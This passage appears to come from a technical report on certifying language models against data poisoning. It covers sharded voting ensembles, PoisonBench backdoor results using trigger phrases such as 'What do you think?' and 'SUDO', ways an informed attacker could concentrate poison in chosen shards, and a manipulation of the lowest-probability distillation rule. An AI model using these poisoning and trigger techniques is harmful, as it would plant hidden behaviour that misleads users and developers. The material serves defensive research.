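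An attacker can concentrate the errors even further. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.90. An attacker then makes it reverse its verdict whenever an answer contains a trigger, which appears in 1% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones. The overall J falls only to 0.88, which still suggests a reliable grader, but J for answers with the trigger is −0.90. A measured error rate therefore can't replace a budget for deliberate changes to the grader.

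### A separate training run for each vote

Partition and vote can be adapted to online learning if each shard contains everything one training run depends on. A fixed rule, such as a hash of each task's identity, assigns tasks, users, graders and environments to shards. A separate agent trains in each shard, using only that shard's resources, and the agents vote at deployment.

An early change can still alter all the later data, but only within one agent's run. The other agents never encounter the corrupted source, so with the same seeds and the same responses from their environments they learn exactly what they would have learned without the attack. An attacker who controls k sources can affect at most k agents, and the familiar condition

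V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

applies. It doesn't matter whether the attacker planned the changes or adapted them during training, because the proof already assumes that every affected agent votes as the attacker wishes. Nor does anyone have to reconstruct a clean log. As with policies learned from logs, the vote certifies the action in a given state, and a claim about a whole episode needs further work.

The number of shards needed is again a problem. Covering the 200 tasks that Guo and colleagues inserted takes at least 401 shards. Dividing their 8,000 mathematics tasks among 401 agents would leave each with about 20. The roughly 100,000 prompts in Olmo 3's final stage would leave each agent about 250, which might be enough if the agents started from a good base model that the developer could defend as clean. Agents that explore separately may also settle on different strategies that work equally well,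 which would split the vote even without an attack.

Decentralised training looks more promising if the unit is a computer. Suppose 20 computers each train their own model on their own answers, and 5 of them are malicious. The certificate needs a lead of 11 votes, so a vote of 16 to 4 is enough. However, this stops the computers from pooling their answers, which was the reason for training together.

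The separation fails if the runs share anything that an attacker can influence:

- **The starting model.** Poison in its training data can reach every agent. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, it was the starting model that carried the habit into reinforcement learning.
- **A learned grader.** One change to its training data can alter the scores in every run. A fixed program that runs tests is safe to share if the developer can treat it as trusted.
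- **A live environment.** If all the agents can reach the same website, its operator can influence every vote. An agent could also leave something on the site that another agent later reads. Each agent therefore needs its own copy, or access only to the services assigned to its shard.
- **Pooled experience.** Shared answers, a shared store of past episodes and averaged weights all carry poison from one run to another.
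- **Decisions based on joint results.** If the developer picks the next tasks or the stopping point from the average score of all the agents, one poisoned agent can change how the others train.

Feedback collected after deployment creates a less obvious link between shards. Users react to the answer that won the vote. If one poisoned agent changes that answer, users' reactions change too, and those reactions may go into every shard's data. The developer can avoid this by showing each user a single agent's answer and training only that agent on the feedback, but users then lose the protection of the vote.

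In principle, the developer can keep showing the winning answer if every answer shown so far has had a certified radius of at least k and each user's feedback goes only to the shard assigned to that user. Honest users have then seen exactly what they would have seen without the attack, so they give the same feedback, and the attacker still controls at most k votes in the next round. The same argument applies to each later round as long as every answer shown has been certified to that radius. After the first answer that isn't, the developer can no longer assume that later data match those of a clean run.

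## Attack tests and running costs of certified models

Every attack within a poisoning certificate's budget should fail. If a tester finds one that succeeds, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the list of data the attacker can reach. The tester learns little if every attack they try fails, because the certificate also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Testers can also use attacks that exceed the budget to see how the model behaves where no guarantee applies.

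### Tests within the budget

The test that takes the least compute requires no training. A program moves k of the recorded votes for a prompt to the attacker's token in the most damaging way, then recounts. This would have exposed the error in Ghitu and Wicker's printed radius for a token that already has votes. It would also settle a conflict between two versions of their theorem. The version in the main text guarantees safety for budgets below the computed radius, while the version in the appendix also includes a budget equal to the radius. Such a budget can produce a tie, so the appendix's version is correct only if ties go against the attacker.

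In another test, the tester inserts one training item and reruns the whole data preparation. Only one shard's files should change. The tester then retrains the model for one of the other shards and checks that the new weights match the old ones exactly. These checks catch shared normalisation constants, deduplication across shards and training code that gives different results on each run.

### The PoisonBench attack

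Ghitu and Wicker also tested their ensembles far beyond the certified budget, using the attack from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for poisoning preference data. The attacker adds "What do you think?" to the end of a prompt and has GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred response so that it mentions a chosen entity, such as Tesla. Attack success is how often the poisoned model mentions the entity when the trigger is present, minus how often a cleanly trained model mentions it.

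Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the HH-RLHF preference pairs and compared one model trained on the full dataset with an ensemble of 20 shard models that voted on each token. The table gives attack success at a sampling temperature of 0.8, first for the single model and then for the ensemble.

| Model | Immigration | Trump | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7% → 0.00% | 47.0% → 1.86% | 37.1% → 2.97% | 48.9% → 5.73% |
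| Gemma2-2B | 3.34% → 0.44% | 5.87% → 1.56% | 8.40% → 0.89% | 13.3% → 1.11% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% → 2.90% | 32.3% → 1.48% | 11.9% → 0.22% | 31.1% → 1.93% |

The ensemble also did better in every case at a temperature of 0.25. The certificate doesn't guarantee any of these results, because the attacker changed about 16,000 of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, and 20 shards can certify at most 10 changes. A hash would put about 800 poisoned pairs in each shard, so every voter learned from poisoned data.

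The ensemble's worst result was for OLMo-1B with Tesla, where the rate of Tesla mentions differed from the clean rate by 5.73 percentage points with the trigger and 6.4 points without it. Tesla appears in only 56 of the original preferred responses, so clean models should rarely mention it, and the change without the trigger was almost certainly an increase. The ensemble no longer had the backdoor but still had a small general bias towards Tesla.

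### Why the ensemble resisted

Splitting a dataset at random leaves the same share of poison in each shard. Wang and Feizi point out that sharding therefore protects a model beyond what the certificate guarantees only if an attack weakens when there are fewer poisoned items, even though their share stays the same. They call this effect "poisoning overfitting", because a model can memorise a few poisoned examples without learning to respond to the trigger in new inputs.

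In tests on ImageNet, the effect of sharding depended heavily on the trigger. When 0.1% of the images (1,281) were poisoned with a single black pixel, using 16 shards cut attack success from 67.36% to 0.35%. With a black square 16 pixels wide, success fell only from 99.49% to 99.00%. When only 32 images were poisoned with the square, sharding cut success from 70.27% to 22.51%.

Ghitu and Wicker's result has two other possible explanations. One is that the shard models learned less of everything, including the clean preferences. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250, so they all made about the same number of passes through their data. But the learning rate took 100 steps to reach its full value in every run, which is 2% of the single model's training and 40% of a shard model's. Ghitu and Wicker do not report how well the ensembles learned the clean preferences.

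The other is the vote itself. Suppose each of 20 models has a 30% chance of choosing "Tesla" as the next word, and they all choose the same harmless word otherwise. Tesla then gets the 11 votes it needs only 1.7% of the time, even though the poison has affected every model. If the chance were 70%, Tesla would win 95% of the time. A more effective attack could therefore succeed more often against the ensemble than against a single model.

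Measuring attack success for each shard model separately would help distinguish these explanations. If the shard models mention Tesla often but the ensemble rarely does, the vote is blocking the attack. If the shard models also rarely mention Tesla, they learned little from the poison, and a longer training run would show whether the short schedule was the reason.

### An attacker who knows about the shards

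PoisonBench's attacker did not know that the developer would use an ensemble. GPT-4o-mini works the entity naturally into each response, so the mentions vary in position and wording, which tends to scatter the poisoned models' votes. An attacker who knew about the voting could open every poisoned response with the same sentence to make the votes agree.

The attacker could also pick a better trigger. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the pairs and found that the trigger "What do you think?" made Llama-3-8B mention Tesla in 5.61% more responses, while "SUDO" raised the figure to 96.57%. Ghitu and Wicker tested only the first trigger.

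An attacker who knows the hash can reword an item until it lands in a chosen shard, which takes about 20 tries with 20 shards. They can then concentrate the poison in the 11 shards needed for a majority. Wang and Feizi describe a hash that multiplies an item's values by randomly chosen weights. Keeping the weights secret would make this targeting difficult, and the certificate would still hold if the weights leaked.

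*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) tests an image defence against an attacker who knows about it. Like voting ensembles, the defence partitions the data, but it works only when the poison ends up in a few of the parts. The attacker ran the partitioning algorithm first and then spread the poison across every part. The defence succeeded in 20 of 24 scenarios, compared with 22 against an attacker who didn't know about it. This result doesn't show how voting ensembles would perform against an informed attacker, which none of these experiments tested.

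A good test also varies the dose and the trigger. Fu and colleagues' fitted curve for Llama-3-8B implies that each extra percentage point of poison roughly quadruples the rate of Tesla mentions, so a test at a single dose can miss a steep rise. In another of their experiments, the poisoned prompts contained the years 2024 and 2025. The model's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 on prompts with those years, and also fell to between 28 and 32 on prompts with 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data.

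Ordinary benchmarks cannot replace attack tests. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reused the PoisonBench pipeline with the topic of AI as the trigger, and the poisoned models still improved on the benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What the ensemble costs to run

Training the ensemble takes little compute when the models start from a shared base. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 tool-use models in under two hours on one GPU, because each model learned from only 100 examples. Every model has to run for every answer, so answering takes a lot of compute.

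| Version | Correct tool | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no added training | 40% | None | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers trained | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, last three layers trained | 54% | 163 | About 25 seconds |

Running the models in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but it would still take 500 times as much computation as running one model.

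Training only the last three of the 16 layers saves computation because the first 13 are identical in every model and need to run only once for each token. For 500 models, this means computing 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513 layers per token instead of 8,000. The predicted speed-up is 5.3 times, close to the 5.9 that Ghitu and Wicker report. This works only while all the models read the same text. If each model writes its own phrase before the vote, their inputs diverge and the shared layers have to run separately for each model.

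The table lacks an important comparison, the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, which Ghitu and Wicker's paper doesn't report in its main text or appendices. If that model chose the right tool 70% of the time, certification would reduce accuracy by 3 percentage points, but at 90% the reduction would be 23 points.

Wang and Feizi report that on ImageNet, a single model trained on all the data was right 52.53% of the time, compared with 35.92% for an ensemble of 3 shards and 18.29% for an ensemble of 16. They reduced computation by giving each shard a narrower network. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one, but labelling the test set took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6. To shrink the shard models this way, a developer fine-tuning a language model would have to choose a smaller base model.

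Checking for harmful text requires further computation. To rule out a 60-token sentence one token at a time, the developer must prompt each of 20 models 60 times, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Checking five-token phrases instead takes 240 prompts, and Ghitu and Wicker found that the guarantees were similar.

The account of the stability experiments leaves it unclear which text the certificates cover. In the main text, the models vote on each token in turn and continue from the winner. According to the appendix, each model generated its answer once, and the researchers stored the answers and grouped the tokens afterwards. These procedures can produce different text after the first disagreement, so certificates from one don't apply to a system that uses the other. The first-token results are the same under both procedures.

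### Distilling the ensemble into one model

A developer could avoid the running cost by having the ensemble write training data for a single student model. Narang and colleagues do this with an ensemble of teacher models, one for each data source. The teachers jointly write new answers to the prompts in the source datasets, and the student, a fresh copy of the base model, trains on those answers.

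Besides the rule that takes the lowest probability any teacher gives a token, there is a base-relative rule. If all the teachers raise a token's probability above the base model's, or all lower it, this rule applies the smallest of their changes. If they disagree about the direction, it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The next table compares the teachers' joint answers with the student's. The wanted behaviour is ending with a joke in every row except the third, where it is identifying what the user is asking for. The first experiment used the lowest-probability rule, and the others used the base-relative rule.

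| Unwanted behaviour | Wanted behaviour, teachers → student | Unwanted behaviour, teachers → student |
|---|---|---|
| A planted opening word from each source | 305 → 301 of 320 | 0 → 0 of 320 |
| Animal preferences hidden in number lists | 88.30% → 86.17% | 1.56 → 0.55 points above base |
| Bad medical advice from three of four teachers | 313 → 312 of 360 | 3 → 2 of 80 |
| Bad medical advice from five of six teachers | 251 → 203 of 320 | 5 → 12 of 320 |

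The student's results were usually close to its teachers', and only one model has to be run. The last row is an exception, although Narang and colleagues caution that differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

They did not test sources that adapt to a known rule, and the lowest-probability rule is seriously vulnerable to them. Suppose an honest teacher gives a harmful token a probability of 1%. A hostile teacher gives it 99.99% and shares the remaining 0.01% among all other tokens. The lowest values are then 1% for the harmful token and at most 0.01% for all other tokens combined, so rescaling raises the harmful token's probability to at least 99%.

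The base-relative rule is much safer. Narang and colleagues state no bound for it, but one follows from the definition. As long as one teacher is honest, each token's value before rescaling lies between the base model's probability and the honest teacher's. The final probability is therefore at most

(larger of the two models' probabilities for the token) ÷ (overlap of the two models),

where the overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If both models give a harmful token at most 1% and their overlap is 0.5, hostile teachers cannot raise it above 2%. This holds for one token after a given text, and the risk adds up over a long answer. It also doesn't carry over to the student, whose behaviour on new prompts depends on how it generalises from the answers.

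#### When a guarantee could survive

A voting certificate could extend to a student model under strict conditions. The developer would take the prompts from a trusted list, let a certified ensemble write the answers, and train the student from a trusted base with a fixed seed. If every answer were stable against k changes, no attack within that budget could alter the student's training data, so training would produce the same student. The guarantee would cover every input, including those with unknown triggers, and running the student would take only the compute of one model.

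This argument fails if even one answer is unstable. In Narang and colleagues' four-teacher experiments, each student trained on 4,096 answers, while Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles certified an average of only six to eight tokens per answer against one change. Discarding unstable answers doesn't solve the problem, because poisoning can also change which answers pass the filter. The developer could instead use a collective certificate to bound how many answers can change, then certify the student's training against that many replacements. No current method certifies training this way for a full language model. Short outputs such as tool names are a more realistic place to start.

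Narang and colleagues' procedure doesn't meet the first condition either, because the prompts come from the same sources as the poison.

### Checks before accepting a certificate

| What the reviewer should do | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Insert one training item, rerun the pipeline and compare every shard | A preparation step that spreads one change to many votes |
| Move exactly k recorded votes to the target, then k + 1 | A wrong radius formula or tie rule |
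| List every model and dataset that the shards share | A poisoned base model or grader behind a unanimous vote |
| Convert the budget into what a real attacker controls | A budget of 250 pages when one website has 5,000 |
| Recount the votes using the deployed decoding method, temperature and seeds | A certificate for text that the system would not produce |
| Compare accuracy with the base model and with one model trained on all the data | A large radius from models that learned nothing, or a hidden loss of accuracy |
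| Attack beyond the budget at several doses, with knowledge of the hash and the vote | Apparent robustness that is due to a weak attack |
| Check that the certified model is the one in use | An ensemble's certificate attached to its distilled student |
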